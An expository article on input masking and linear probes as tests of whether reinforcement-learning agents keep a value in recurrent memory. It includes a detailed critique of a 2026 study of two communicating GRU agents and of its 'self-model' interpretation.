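# Masking an agent's input to test whether it carries information in recurrent memory

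## What the test asks, and the terms it needs

Input masking tests whether an artificial agent has kept a piece of information in memory. The experimenter shows the agent the information once, at the start of a task, then removes it from all later input. If the agent's later behaviour still depends on the information, something must have preserved it in between. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, but psychologists ran an early version of it on rats, raccoons and children before the First World War.

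Suppose an agent sees a circle, a square or a triangle for one step. Nine steps after seeing it, the agent has to press one of three buttons, and only the button matching the symbol gives a reward. Nothing the agent can see when it chooses reveals which button is correct. An agent that guesses will be right about a third of the time. An agent that is right every time has either remembered the symbol or solved the task another way, and much of the work in running such a test is ruling out the second possibility. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses the same numbers, three values and ten steps, for two agents that each see their own state once.

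### Agents, observations and hidden states

The agent is a program that receives input and chooses an action at each step. An episode is one run from the symbol to the button press. Each episode in this task has ten steps, numbered t = 0 to t = 9, and starts with a new symbol drawn at random. The agent's observation at step t, written x_t, is the list of numbers it receives at that step. The reward is the number the task returns for an action, such as 1 for the right button and 0 for a wrong one, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from what it has received. The symbol, written s, is the private value, information that only the agent receives, and only at the first step.

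The button task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because its underlying state includes the symbol throughout the episode, but the agent observes the symbol for only one step. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current observation contains everything needed to act well, so the history, meaning all the observations and actions so far, adds nothing. In a POMDP, as Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, the latest observation and action are no longer enough to predict the next observation and reward, so the policy has to draw on the history.

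It does not need every detail of that history. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, use the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the history. The belief is enough for acting optimally. In the button task, an agent that remembers the symbol it saw gives that symbol probability 1, while an agent that has lost it can only give each symbol 1/3.

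Whether an agent can remember s depends on the design of its network. A feedforward network computes its output from its current input alone, so if it is given one step at a time, it is a memoryless agent. At t = 9 it receives the same input after a circle as after a triangle, so its action can't depend on which one appeared. A recurrent network also takes in a vector that it produced one step earlier, called the hidden state. It computes h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t), where h_t is the hidden state at step t and u is the learned update, and chooses its action from h_t. Since h_0 depends on x_0, h_1 depends on h_0, and so on, the symbol can influence the button press, though training does not guarantee that it will.

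A hidden state is a list of numbers, 128 of them in Wu and Xiao's agents, and inspecting them doesn't reveal whether they encode a symbol. Experimenters usually test for this with a linear probe. After training the agent, the experimenter freezes it, runs it through many episodes, and records the hidden state at some step together with the symbol that opened the episode. A linear classifier then learns to predict the symbol from the hidden state. It gives each symbol k a score, w_k · h_t + b_k, and picks the highest. Its accuracy on fresh episodes is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common symbol, here 1/3.

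### Masking, and what follows from success

Masking means replacing the private value with a constant, usually zeros, at every step after the first:

x_t = (s, c_t, t) at t = 0

x_t = (0, c_t, t) at t = 1, 2, …, 9

Here c_t is everything else in the observation, such as scenery or messages from other agents, and t is a clock. Designers typically write s as a one-hot code, with (1, 0, 0) for the circle, (0, 1, 0) for the square and (0, 0, 1) for the triangle, so the mask (0, 0, 0) matches none of them. If a designer instead numbered the symbols 0, 1 and 2, with 0 for the circle, masking with 0 would show the agent a circle at every later step.

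The inference runs as follows.

1. Some reward after t = 0 depends on s, and no single way of acting earns it for all three symbols.
2. Later inputs do not contain s. More exactly, for any fixed sequence of actions, the inputs from t = 1 onwards have the same distribution whichever symbol came first.
3. So an agent that reliably beats chance after t = 0 must have carried s forward from the first step.

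Chance here means choosing correctly with probability 1/K, where K is the number of equally likely targets. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALER* that an agent without memory cannot do better than this on tasks of this kind.

Step 2 can fail without anyone noticing. Tao and colleagues discuss a popular family of benchmarks that hide either the velocities or the positions of a simulated body. When the velocities are hidden, the agent can work them out from the last few positions, so the mask creates almost no need to remember anything. A leak is a route by which later inputs reveal the masked value. An agent can use a leak to score perfectly with no memory of the first step.

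The clause about a fixed sequence of actions is needed because an agent can change its own later inputs. An agent that can move might walk to the left wall after a circle and to the right wall after a triangle, then use its position at t = 9 to work out the answer. In that case the environment has leaked nothing, and the agent has carried s through its position in the room. A carrier is anything through which information can travel from one step to a later one, such as the hidden state, a body position, a message that comes back, or a stored note. Success on a well-made task shows that some carrier held the value of s, but not which one.

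The required memory is the minimum information, in bits, that an agent must carry past a given step to act correctly later. In the button task, with three equally likely symbols, it is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, from the first step until the press. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, describe a task in which the required memory changes over time. A robot sees on which side to grasp an object and in which of two slots to place it, and then waits. It needs two bits during the wait, one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. The correct action during the wait is the same in all four cases, so the robot's behaviour during those steps doesn't reveal what it remembers. The same is true of steps 1 to 8 of the button task if the agent has nothing to do until the end.

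### Is it carried, is it in the hidden state, is it used?

The score is evidence only of whether the agent carried the value. If the task meets the first two conditions and the agent presses the right button well over a third of the time, the experimenter can conclude that it did, without looking inside the agent. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have forgotten the symbol, or it may still hold the symbol but never have learned which button goes with it.

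Finding out whether the value is in the hidden state requires a probe. A robot can succeed with little in its hidden state by leaning towards the correct slot during the wait, so Li and colleagues probe its pose as well as its network. They also report that a readout can underestimate what the network holds. On the two-bit robot task, a compressed readout from a recurrent network showed only 1.06 bits because the rest was in a part of the network's state that the readout did not cover. To avoid this, they build the agent so that a single discrete code is the only internal information passed from one step to the next. This makes the measurement clean, but it means testing a specially built agent. They also ask whether the memory holds more than the task requires, and insist on first settling whether it holds enough.

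Even a perfect probe can't show whether the agent uses the information the probe finds. A recurrent network with random, untrained weights can have some trace of x_0 in h_1 because it computes h_1 from x_0, and a probe may detect that trace. Experimenters therefore also probe an untrained control, which is the same network before any learning. To show that the agent uses the information, they have to intervene. In a memory transplant, for instance, the experimenter takes the hidden state from an episode that opened with a circle, places it in an episode that opened with a triangle, and watches which button the agent presses. If the agent now presses the circle's button, the stored value affected its choice.

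### From lit doors to T-mazes

The design predates computers and was used in *The delayed reaction in animals and children* (Hunter, 1913). Spear describes the procedure in the encyclopedia entry *Hunter, Walter S. (1889-1954)*. A hungry animal first learned that food lay behind whichever of three doors had a light on. Hunter then switched the light off before letting the animal choose, and varied the delay to find the longest one after which each subject could still choose correctly: about ten seconds for rats, twenty-five for raccoons, five minutes for dogs and twenty minutes for a six-year-old child.

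The rats turned out to be using their posture as the carrier. Each rat kept its body pointed at the correct door for the whole delay and then responded by what Graham (1958), in *Walter Samuel Hunter*, calls "following his nose". So the ten seconds may measure how long a rat can hold a pose. Raccoons and children could turn away during the delay and still choose correctly. Hunter thought the raccoons probably relied on a bodily sensation, which they could revive when they had to choose, rather than a mental picture of the light. In *A Reply to Professor Cole*, written to a critic, he called whatever stood in for the absent light "very probably kinaesthetic".

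The problem came back when physiologists began recording from single neurons in monkeys. Wang (2005), in *Discovering spatial working memory fields in prefrontal cortex*, recounts how two groups found cells that kept firing through the delay, an obvious candidate for the memory. But neither group had controlled where the monkeys were looking, so a monkey could have kept its eyes on the right spot instead of remembering it. In 1989 Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic made their monkeys fixate the centre of a screen while a cue flashed at the edge, wait a few seconds, and then look to where the cue had been. The delay activity persisted under this control. It also broke down on trials where the monkey looked the wrong way, which shows that the stored signal correlates with behaviour but not that it causes it.

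Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, applied the delayed-cue task to recurrent networks, using a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor, where its observation is a "road sign", either 011 or 110, that indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. The observation is 101 in the rest of the corridor and 010 at the junction, so fixed patterns replace the zeros in the formula above. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong turn −0.1, and either ends the episode. Standing still also earns −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 squares, with ten training runs at each length, and counted a run as a success if the agent turned correctly more than 80% of the time. Agents built on long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with protected memory cells, succeeded in every run up to length 50.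 A simpler recurrent network failed at much shorter lengths, as did a table-based agent with one memory bit that it could switch on and off.

Bakker's paper also has a second task that literally masks an input with zeros. The agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and in half the episodes the two actions are swapped. An input unit indicates the mode for the first 50 time steps and is zero from then on. The simpler recurrent network learned to balance the pole for only those 50 steps. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance it indefinitely, and the other eight balanced it for hundreds or thousands of steps. This task tests memory less cleanly than the maze does, because an agent could in principle rediscover the mode by pushing the cart and observing which way it moves.

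Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, distinguish memory from credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions led to a reward. By their estimate, Bakker's maze requires both over the full length of the episode, so an agent may fail it for reasons unrelated to memory. Their Passive T-Maze keeps the cue and the junction but cuts the credit assignment length to a single step, and they ran it with delays of up to 1,500 steps.

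Later versions of the task require the agent to update or reinterpret the cue as well as remember it. In the Endless T-Maze, from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), the agent meets one junction after another, and each new corridor brings a cue that cancels the last. When the researchers decoded the new cue from the agent's internal state, a single write to memory raised their accuracy from 0.52, barely above chance, to 0.99. The same paper gives a formula for the gap an agent has to bridge, ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1, for a cue that appears at step t_e, lasts Δt steps and matters at step t_r. The button task has ξ = 9, and any task whose smallest gap exceeds 1 requires memory. The Rune T-Maze in *ALER* shows a two-way cue in the first observation, masks it, and scatters markers along the corridor that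 can reverse its meaning. *CheeseBench* (2026) applies Hunter's format to language models in a delayed task where the model sees a sample, waits, and must then pick the option that does not match it.

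## A worked case: two agents that see their own state once

Wu and Xiao want to know whether features that appear in theories of consciousness, such as a system representing its own states, can arise in agents that start with no language and learn only from reward. Their two agents invent a code for telling each other about themselves, and most of the paper concerns that code and what an agent does when the channel garbles one of its messages. Memory is not the paper's main subject, but an agent must remember its state to keep acting on it or sending messages about it. The memory test is small and uses an ordinary mask, and the appendices give enough detail to check most of it.

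### The game

At the start of an episode the environment gives each agent a private state s, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a context c, which during training is a number from 0 to 5. It draws all four values uniformly and independently, so an episode can open in 3² × 6² = 324 ways. At each of the ten steps an agent sends one token from a vocabulary of seven, one of which means silence, and takes two actions, each a choice of 0, 1 or 2. One action depends on the agent's own state and the other on its partner's. For agent i with partner j, the correct choices are

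own-state action = (s_i + c_i + t) mod 3

partner-state action = (s_j + c_i + t) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. Both formulas use the acting agent's own context. The agent observes its state, its context, the clock and the token its partner sent one step earlier, all in one-hot form. From t = 1 onwards zeros replace the state, while the context and the clock stay visible.

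For an agent whose context is 4, the correct own-state actions are:

| Own state | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | … | t = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | … | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | … | 0 |

Every column contains each action once, so an agent that knows its context and the time but has lost its state has no reason to prefer any action, and will be right a third of the time. It can't pick the right action at t = 0 and repeat it, because the right action changes at every step. It can't learn from feedback during the episode either, since its observation includes neither its rewards nor its past actions. The agent must remember log₂ 3 bits, as in the button task.

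The agent could in principle store those bits in another form. Since c_i never changes, storing (s_i + c_i) mod 3 would be enough to get every own-state action right. But the agent also has to send messages to its partner, which adds its own context to s_i and never learns c_i. The partner therefore needs s_i itself, which gives the agent good reason to store the plain state.

The agent never observes its partner's state. The first token is sent at t = 0 and arrives at t = 1, so the partner-state action at t = 0 is always a guess. Even a perfect pair can average only (1/3 + 9)/10, or about 0.933, on that action. This delay is useful for interpreting the probe results.

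Wu and Xiao mask the state in both training and evaluation, a detail that matters when judging any test of this kind. If an agent always sees its state during training, training does not reward storing it, and masking the state only at test time would measure whatever the network happened to keep. The appendix makes clear that the agents trained under the mask, although one phrase in the results, that the state is "masked from the probe input", could suggest that it was masked only at test time.

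### The agents and their training

Each agent is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of the hidden state to overwrite at each step. Three linear output layers, or heads, compute the token, the own-state action and the partner-state action from the 128-number hidden state. Linear heads and linear probes both compute weighted sums of these numbers, so the probe tests for information in a form that the heads could use.

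The two agents share no weights, and Wu and Xiao trained each with its own actor-critic learner. In this method, the network also estimates how much reward to expect, and training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the estimate. At first an agent's score at each step is the average of its two results, so one correct action gives half the score. Later the agent scores only if both actions are correct. The two agents receive the average of their scores, minus a small penalty for each token an agent sends. The penalty rises late in training to encourage silence. After training, about two steps pass on average between spoken tokens, so an agent also has to remember what it last heard.

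A pair moves on from the first phase once it reaches 85% on both kinds of action, or after 18,000 updates if it never does. An agent that forgot its state after the first step, and got no help from its partner, would average only (1 + 9 × 1/3)/10 = 40% on the own-state action. A pair that passes the threshold is therefore already carrying the state somehow, so the curriculum selects for remembering. This makes it less surprising that all ten training runs ended with agents that remember.

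Each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor and used 60,000 updates of 65,536 episodes, or almost four billion episodes in total. There are only 324 possible openings, so an agent meets each one about twelve million times. Wu and Xiao do not rule out that the agents learned something like a lookup table, and the agents' actions do fall to chance on contexts left out of training. This would be a serious problem for a claim about reasoning, but it is mostly harmless for a claim about memory, because an agent that looks up its action at t = 9 still needs the state to find the right entry.

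They trained two versions of the agents. In one, each agent also receives an echo, a copy of its own previous token, except that the channel replaces a quarter of the tokens with random ones. In the other, the echo slot always contains the silence token. The echo is there for the part of the paper on garbled messages, but it could also carry information about an agent's state from one step to the next, because the agent's tokens encode its state.

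### What the probes found

Wu and Xiao fitted their linear probes to hidden states from 10,000 fresh episodes. They used logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. They added an L2 penalty of strength 0.01 to discourage large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns in the 128 numbers. One set of probes predicts the agent's own state from h_t, and another predicts its partner's. Chance is 1/3 for both.

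| What the probe predicts | Echo in training? | Accuracy at t = 0 | Accuracy by t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own state | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Own state | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Partner's state | Yes | 0.334 | 0.999 |
| Partner's state | No | 0.336 | 1.000 |

The own-state probe scores 1.000 at all ten steps, and with the echo the spread across the ten runs is 0.000.

The own-state score at t = 0 is not evidence of memory, because the network computes h_0 from an input that still contains the state. A network that lost this information one step later would score just as well. The scores provide evidence of memory from t = 1 onward, and the score at t = 9 is the strongest evidence because by then the network has updated its hidden state nine times with zeros in place of the state.

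A perfect score is a reason to suspect the probe, and the partner's state provides a useful check. It has three equally likely values, like the agent's own state, and the probe reads it from the same hidden states with the same settings. If the probe could reach high accuracy by fitting noise, or if a bug had leaked the labels into its input, it would probably also do well on the partner's state at t = 0. Its accuracy there is 0.334, which is chance level. Accuracy then rises as messages arrive, which is the only way the agent can get information about its partner's state. The probe therefore recovers a state only when the agent has had access to it.

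This check works only at t = 0, before any message has arrived, which is also the only step at which the own-state score doesn't count as evidence. After that, the agent has information about both states, so there is no unknown state to compare against. The check also can't show whether training contributed to the result. At t = 0, an untrained network would score at chance on the partner's state for the same reason a trained one does, and it might still hold a readable trace of its own state.

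In the runs without the echo, the own-state probe still scores 1.000 throughout, which rules out the note-to-self explanation. Wu and Xiao infer that retention depends on the recurrent memory, and the agents' behaviour fits this. Agents choose the correct own-state action 97.5% of the time, even when silence replaces all of the partner's messages, so they do not need the partner to remind them of their own state. They choose the correct partner-state action 91.1% of the time with messages, close to the ceiling of 93.3%, and their accuracy falls to chance without them.

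The probe finds the own state every time, yet the agents get 2.5% of the own-state actions wrong. These errors probably arise when the network combines the stored state with the context and the clock to choose an action, rather than from forgetting. The probe would have missed the errors on its own, and without it the behavioural score might have suggested that the agents occasionally forget.

### Two controls that the paper does not report

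Wu and Xiao report no trained memoryless agent. They say that such agents fail "by construction". The calculation above supports this when the messages are off, since an agent without memory could average at most 0.4 on the own-state action, and their agents reach 0.975. The argument is weaker when the messages are on, because a partner that remembers could send the state back. A trained feedforward agent would have shown whether that happens in practice. Still, the silent-partner result covers most of what this control would have shown, so the missing control matters little.

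The paper also reports no untrained control, which is a more serious gap. Its claim that the agents "develop" a persistent representation of their state implies that training produced it. If the untrained network scored near 1/3 by t = 9, training must have built the latch. If it also scored close to 1.000, the probe result would come from using GRUs with 128 units and ten-step episodes, and training might only have taught the heads to use a trace that was already there.

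The behavioural score shows that the trained agents have learned to act on the state, which agents with random weights would not do, but it doesn't show that they had to learn to keep it. The random-weight control needs no agent training, only a forward pass through the episodes and another logistic regression, so anyone repeating the experiment should include it.

Some of the limits the paper does list concern memory. The mask removes the state completely after one step, whereas information about oneself usually fades gradually in natural settings. The agents' weights are frozen after training, and the experiment is small. The agents also have no bodies, which Wu and Xiao count as a limitation because real cognition is tied to perception and movement. For a memory test this is an advantage, because the agents can't keep the answer in their posture as Hunter's rats could.

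### Is a remembered state a self-model?

In most places Wu and Xiao call the finding a "persistent state representation", which is a fair description. In an appendix they go further and call it a "persistent self-model". They offer an answer to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's question of why a system should have a model of itself at all. The agent, they say, has to keep a record of its state to do the task, because it sees that state once but must act on it at every later step. Elsewhere they describe the retained state as a minimal form of continuity over time, and as a precursor of what the psychologist Endel Tulving called autonoetic consciousness, the ability to mentally re-experience one's own past.

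One can accept all the data and still object to calling s_i a "self" state. Suppose the experimenters had called it "the colour of the lamp in agent i's room". The input units, the zeros, the rewards and the trained weights would all be the same. The network would store the lamp's colour exactly as it stores the "self" state, and much as Bakker's agents stored a road sign in the T-maze. The environment picks s at random and delivers it through three input units, and s does not describe the agent's network, its history or what it can do. On this view, the experiment shows that a recurrent network can store a cue, and "self" is the experimenters' label for that cue.

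The probe results add to the objection, because by t = 2 probes can decode the partner's state from the hidden state about as well as the agent's own (0.999 against 1.000). If retaining a value for a whole episode were enough for a self-model, the agent would have an equally good model of its partner. The two values differ in how they entered the hidden state and how the agent uses them, and the retention test measures neither.

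Wu and Xiao make two points that bear on this objection, though they don't address it directly. First, only agent i receives s_i first-hand. They compare this to any creature with a location, which perceives its own surroundings and not someone else's. The state is the agent's own because of the agent's place in the game, so no human idea of a self has to be built in. Second, the state determines which token the agent intends to send and sends, and the agent then compares the echo with the intended token. They base their case for a self on this whole loop, which includes the remembered state.

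The experimenters also tested the objection that agents react to a garbled echo merely because they have learned to use an input line they were given. They trained further agents with a yoked echo, which consists of tokens the same agent sent in a different episode. A yoked echo has the same token frequencies as a real one but no connection with what the agent has just sent. Changing the returned token made agents with a real echo about 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. For agents with a yoked echo, it changed that probability by about 0.0002 percentage points. So the agents with a real echo had learned to relate it to their own message, and a stream of plausible tokens was not enough to produce the reaction.

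That is good evidence about the echo, but it doesn't carry over to the stored state, for which they report no matching control. In such a control, each agent would see a second cue at t = 0, just as necessary for reward but about something else, and the experimenters would check whether the network stores or uses it differently from the cue called "self". If it didn't, the label "self" would add nothing. In the existing experiment, the partner's state is the closest to such a cue, and the network retains it just as well. So on retention alone, the objection seems right, because calling the stored state a "self-model" gives us no predictions about the probe or the actions beyond those we would make by calling it a "stored cue".

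The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Wu and Xiao call the memory result one of their "expected outcomes" and say it follows from recurrent memory under partial observability. They treat it as a check that their method works, and present the reaction to garbled messages as the discovery. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the agents are conscious. They borrow an old distinction between the self as something known and the self as the knower, and say that their agents show only the first.

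Another reason to be careful with the word "persistent" is that the agent in this game needs its state at every step and can be rewarded at each one for having kept it. The learner never has to discover that an observation will matter much later, because it already matters at the next step. In the button task, the agent has nothing to do for eight steps but must still remember the symbol. Wu and Xiao acknowledge, when discussing a variant in which the state changes partway through, that they did not test whether the retained state survives an interval with no task demand. The main game has no such interval either. People still know who they are when nobody asks, so anyone who wants to call the stored state a self-model should want this tested. The experimenters could easily do so by rewarding neither action from t = 1 to t = 8, keeping the agents silent during those steps, and probing the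 hidden state along the way.

### Another search for a self-model

Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, also use probes to look for a self-model, but they probe for the agent's position. They start from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that core consciousness requires a model of the self, a model of the world and a representation of how the two relate. Their agents play in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small levels of the dungeon game NetHack. An agent starts at a random place in a room of 15 by 15 squares and has up to 300 steps to find a randomly placed staircase. It earns 1 for reaching the staircase and loses 0.001 for each step. Some versions add monsters or hidden traps that teleport the agent. After training, the researchers fit a small classifier to the activations of each layer and test whether it can predict the agent's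 position.

Their first agent had no recurrent memory and received the whole map as input. Decoding its position from the activations is therefore like decoding an agent's own state at t = 0 in the communication game, because the current input contains the answer. Later agents had an LSTM and, in the most restricted setting, saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around themselves. An empty patch of floor looks the same in most of the room, so an agent there can determine its position only by combining what it saw earlier with how it has moved since. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), which reviews the study, reports that position was decodable especially in agents with recurrent memory and a restricted view. It calls the result a structural precursor that falls short of a full self-model.

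Position is more plausibly a fact about the agent than an arbitrary number is, because it changes when the agent moves and depends partly on the agent's choices. But Immertreu and colleagues define a self-model as a network's representation of its *internal* state, and a location in a room is hard to fit under that definition. They treat a decodable position as evidence of a world model in their outline of the method, but as evidence of both a world model and a self-model in their abstract.

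Immertreu and colleagues' design is also weaker as a test of memory. Whenever a wall comes into view, it tells the agent something about its position, so later inputs supply part of the value it is supposed to remember. The agent can also find a randomly placed staircase by searching, without knowing its coordinates, so success doesn't establish that it kept track of them. Immertreu and colleagues note that a probe scoring above chance may have found only something correlated with the feature of interest. In Wu and Xiao's game, the agent needs the state to act correctly, which makes the evidence for memory much stronger, though what it remembers has less to do with a self.

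## Designing a task in which the value must be remembered

An agent can find a staircase by searching, without having its location in memory. A designer can rule this out before training by choosing how the value arises, which rewards depend on it, how long the agent must remember it and when the mask applies. The designer can then calculate how many bits a successful agent must carry at each step, and compare that with how many a trained network carries.

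### The value and the reward

The value should be random and independent of everything the agent sees later. Wu and Xiao achieve this by drawing both states and both contexts separately. If they had given low contexts to agents in state 0 and high contexts to the rest, the visible context would have revealed something about the state throughout the episode. Making the values equally likely also makes them harder to guess. With three equally likely symbols, an agent must carry 1.585 bits, and a blind guess succeeds a third of the time. If one symbol starts 80% of episodes and the other two start 10% each, the information falls to 0.92 bits. Always guessing the most common symbol then succeeds 80% of the time, so an agent that remembers can do only slightly better than one that guesses.

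The mask must not depend on the value either, because a pattern of gaps can itself carry information. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, trained networks to recognise 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, taken in a children's intensive care unit. One LSTM received only a record of which measurements were missing in each hour. It scored 0.841 on a scale where a perfect ranking of diagnoses scores 1 and a ranking by how common they are scores 0.713. Staff decide which tests to run, so the gaps reflect what they suspect. In a memory task, the mask could similarly reveal the value if it looked different for different values, as it would if a bug zeroed two of the three input units but not the triangle's.

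Some reward after the mask must depend on the value, and each value should require a different action. If the circle and the square shared a button, an agent could forget which of the two it saw and still score perfectly. If the agent kept only what it needed, a probe for all three symbols would be right at most two thirds of the time, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the agent's memory was faulty.

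Tao and colleagues propose checking a task for memory improvability, which means that an agent scores clearly better when it receives more of the state and everything else about it stays roughly equal. An experimenter can train the same memoryless agent design twice, once with the value visible at every step and once with it masked. If the score barely changes, the task offers little reward for remembering the value. When Tao and colleagues hid positions or velocities in simulated walking bodies, recurrent networks more often than not beat memoryless agents that saw everything, so recurrent networks must have some advantage there besides recovering the hidden numbers.

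### The delay and the number of values

In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) measure the delay with the formula given earlier, ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1. Their worked example sets Δt = 0 for a cue that occupies a single observation. ξ then counts the observations from the cue to the decision, including both, so the button task has ξ = 10 rather than the 9 that Δt = 1 gives. The choice of Δt matters because, under their rule, a task requires memory if its smallest ξ exceeds 1. Wu and Xiao's agents first need the remembered state one step after seeing it, so the smallest ξ is 2 with Δt = 0 and the task counts as requiring memory. Setting Δt = 1 would reduce ξ to 1 and wrongly class the task as needing no memory.

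The minimum delay depends on how many steps of input the agent can take in at once. A recurrent network takes in one, so it needs its hidden state for any gap of 2 or more. An attention-based agent can look directly at a window of stored past inputs, so if the window includes the cue, the agent doesn't need to have carried it in compressed form. To test whether such an agent can remember beyond its window, the designer has to make every gap longer than the window.

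Mixing short and long delays can hide an agent's failure to remember over the long ones. Cherepanov and colleagues tested an attention-based agent with windows of 22 and 14 steps on a corridor task that required it to recall a cue. The agent scored well with both windows when the delay varied between 7 and 22 steps, but failed with the 14-step window when every delay was 22 steps. Published tasks often mix delays over a much wider range. In ViZDoom-Two-Colors, one of the tasks they list, delays run from 2 to 2,055 steps. A designer should either fix the delay or report the score separately for each delay.

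With n equally likely values, the agent must remember log₂ n bits, and a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/n. Increasing n makes guessing less likely to succeed but requires the network to store more information. Li and colleagues found that training succeeded less often as the number of bits and the delay grew.

### Masking in training as well as testing

Suppose an agent always saw its symbol during training and fails when the experimenter masks the symbol at test time. The experimenter can't tell from the score whether the agent stored nothing, or stored the symbol but was disrupted by an input of zeros, which it had never seen before.

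Image classifiers have no memory, so they show how strong the second effect can be on its own. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that finds the tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible. The errors lean towards one class, a pattern called missingness bias. The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), which reports that some image networks seemed to rely more on the pattern of the mask than on what remained of the picture. An agent with the same bias might press one button whatever symbol it had seen, which would look exactly like forgetting.

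Wu and Xiao similarly explain that their recurrent agents act at chance on contexts left out of training because the input units for those contexts had never been active. The hidden state still picks up the partner's state from incoming messages. So an unfamiliar input can ruin an agent's behaviour even when the information it needs is in memory.

Training with the mask makes zeroed inputs familiar and encourages the network to store the value. To compare one agent with and without the mask, an experimenter can decide at random whether to apply it in each training episode. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that this random choice must not depend on the input, because otherwise the choice of what to hide can reveal information about the input.

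Someone judging a finished agent may be unable to retrain it. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network frozen and fit a linear layer to its outputs, so that its predictions on masked inputs match those on intact ones. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias caused by masking about as well as more demanding methods, and sometimes better. If it restored a masked agent's performance, information about the value must have reached the agent's outputs. A failure would be inconclusive, because in a recurrent network the unfamiliar input also disturbs the hidden state at every step, which a correction at the output can't undo.

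The designer also has to choose what replaces the value. The replacement can be all zeros or an explicit "missing" symbol, which is a fourth input unit that is on only when the value is masked, making the masked code (0, 0, 0, 1). For one-hot values, the two options are equivalent in any network that begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and adding a constant, as GRUs and LSTMs do. This is because the fourth unit always equals 1 minus the sum of the other three, so the network can get the same effect by adjusting the constant and the existing weights.

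The choice of replacement value matters when the masked value is a single number, such as a temperature, for which zero may be a real reading. *Explaining by Removing* gives two remedies: a replacement that never occurs in the data, or a separate input that marks the value as missing. Lipton and colleagues note that a recurrent network might learn on its own to treat exact zeros as missing. Adding explicit markers still raised their LSTM's score from 0.866 to 0.873, though in their data, whether a value was missing was itself informative. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* that a network's output can vary widely with the share of its inputs that are missing, which is a reason to zero the same number of inputs in every episode.

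### What the current action needs and what must be kept

Li and colleagues ask how much memory an agent needs to reproduce a given expert, a fixed policy that counts as correct. In the button task, the expert waits for eight steps and then presses the correct button. During the wait, each action depends only on the current observation, so an agent needs no memory to choose it. But an agent that discards the symbol during the wait will fail at step 9. The agent must therefore remember anything that a later action will depend on, unless later observations will supply it in time.

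The formal version uses conditional entropy, H(X | Y), which is the average number of bits needed to specify X for someone who already knows Y. Let G_t be the group of situations that share the current observation x_t and in which the expert acts the same way. Choosing the current action then requires H(G_t | x_t) bits.

To find what must be kept, one needs a rule for when two histories may share a memory state. Call the histories p and q. A continuation u is one action together with the observation that follows it, and pu is the history p extended by u. Li and colleagues call p and q compatible at step t if

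1. they end in the same observation and the expert acts the same way after both, and
2. for every continuation u that could follow both, pu and qu are compatible at step t + 1.

At the final step, only the first condition applies. "Acts the same way" means that each action has the same probability, so the rule also covers experts that choose at random. If compatibility sorts the histories into separate groups, Γ_t is the group containing the current history, and the required memory is H(Γ_t | x_t).

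Here is the calculation, in bits, for the button task and for the own-state action in Wu and Xiao's game, leaving messages aside:

| Task | Quantity | Step 0 | Steps 1–8 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button task | Needed for the current action | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Button task | Must be kept | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Communication game | Needed for the current action | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Communication game | Must be kept | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

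The entries for step 0 are zero because the value is still in the observation. The memory requirement returns to zero after the value is last used. The two tasks require the same memory, but only the button task requires the agent to hold information during steps when it has no use for it. Li and colleagues call the difference between the two quantities anticipatory memory. It is 1.585 bits for eight steps of the button task and zero throughout the game.

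How much the agent must remember depends on how many different behaviours the values call for. Li and colleagues checked this with three equally likely hidden states. In two of them, the expert chose between the same two actions with the same probabilities, so the agent has to remember only whether it saw the third state, which takes 0.918 bits. In all 64 training runs, the network gave the two equivalent states the same memory code.

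### Two cues, and a cue shown twice

In Li and colleagues' robot task, the robot receives two independent cues, a grasp side and a placement slot. Each cue has two values, so there are four equally likely histories. The robot waits before the grasp and again before the placement. The memory requirement falls from 2 bits to 1 after the grasp and to 0 after the placement, which follows from the compatibility rule.

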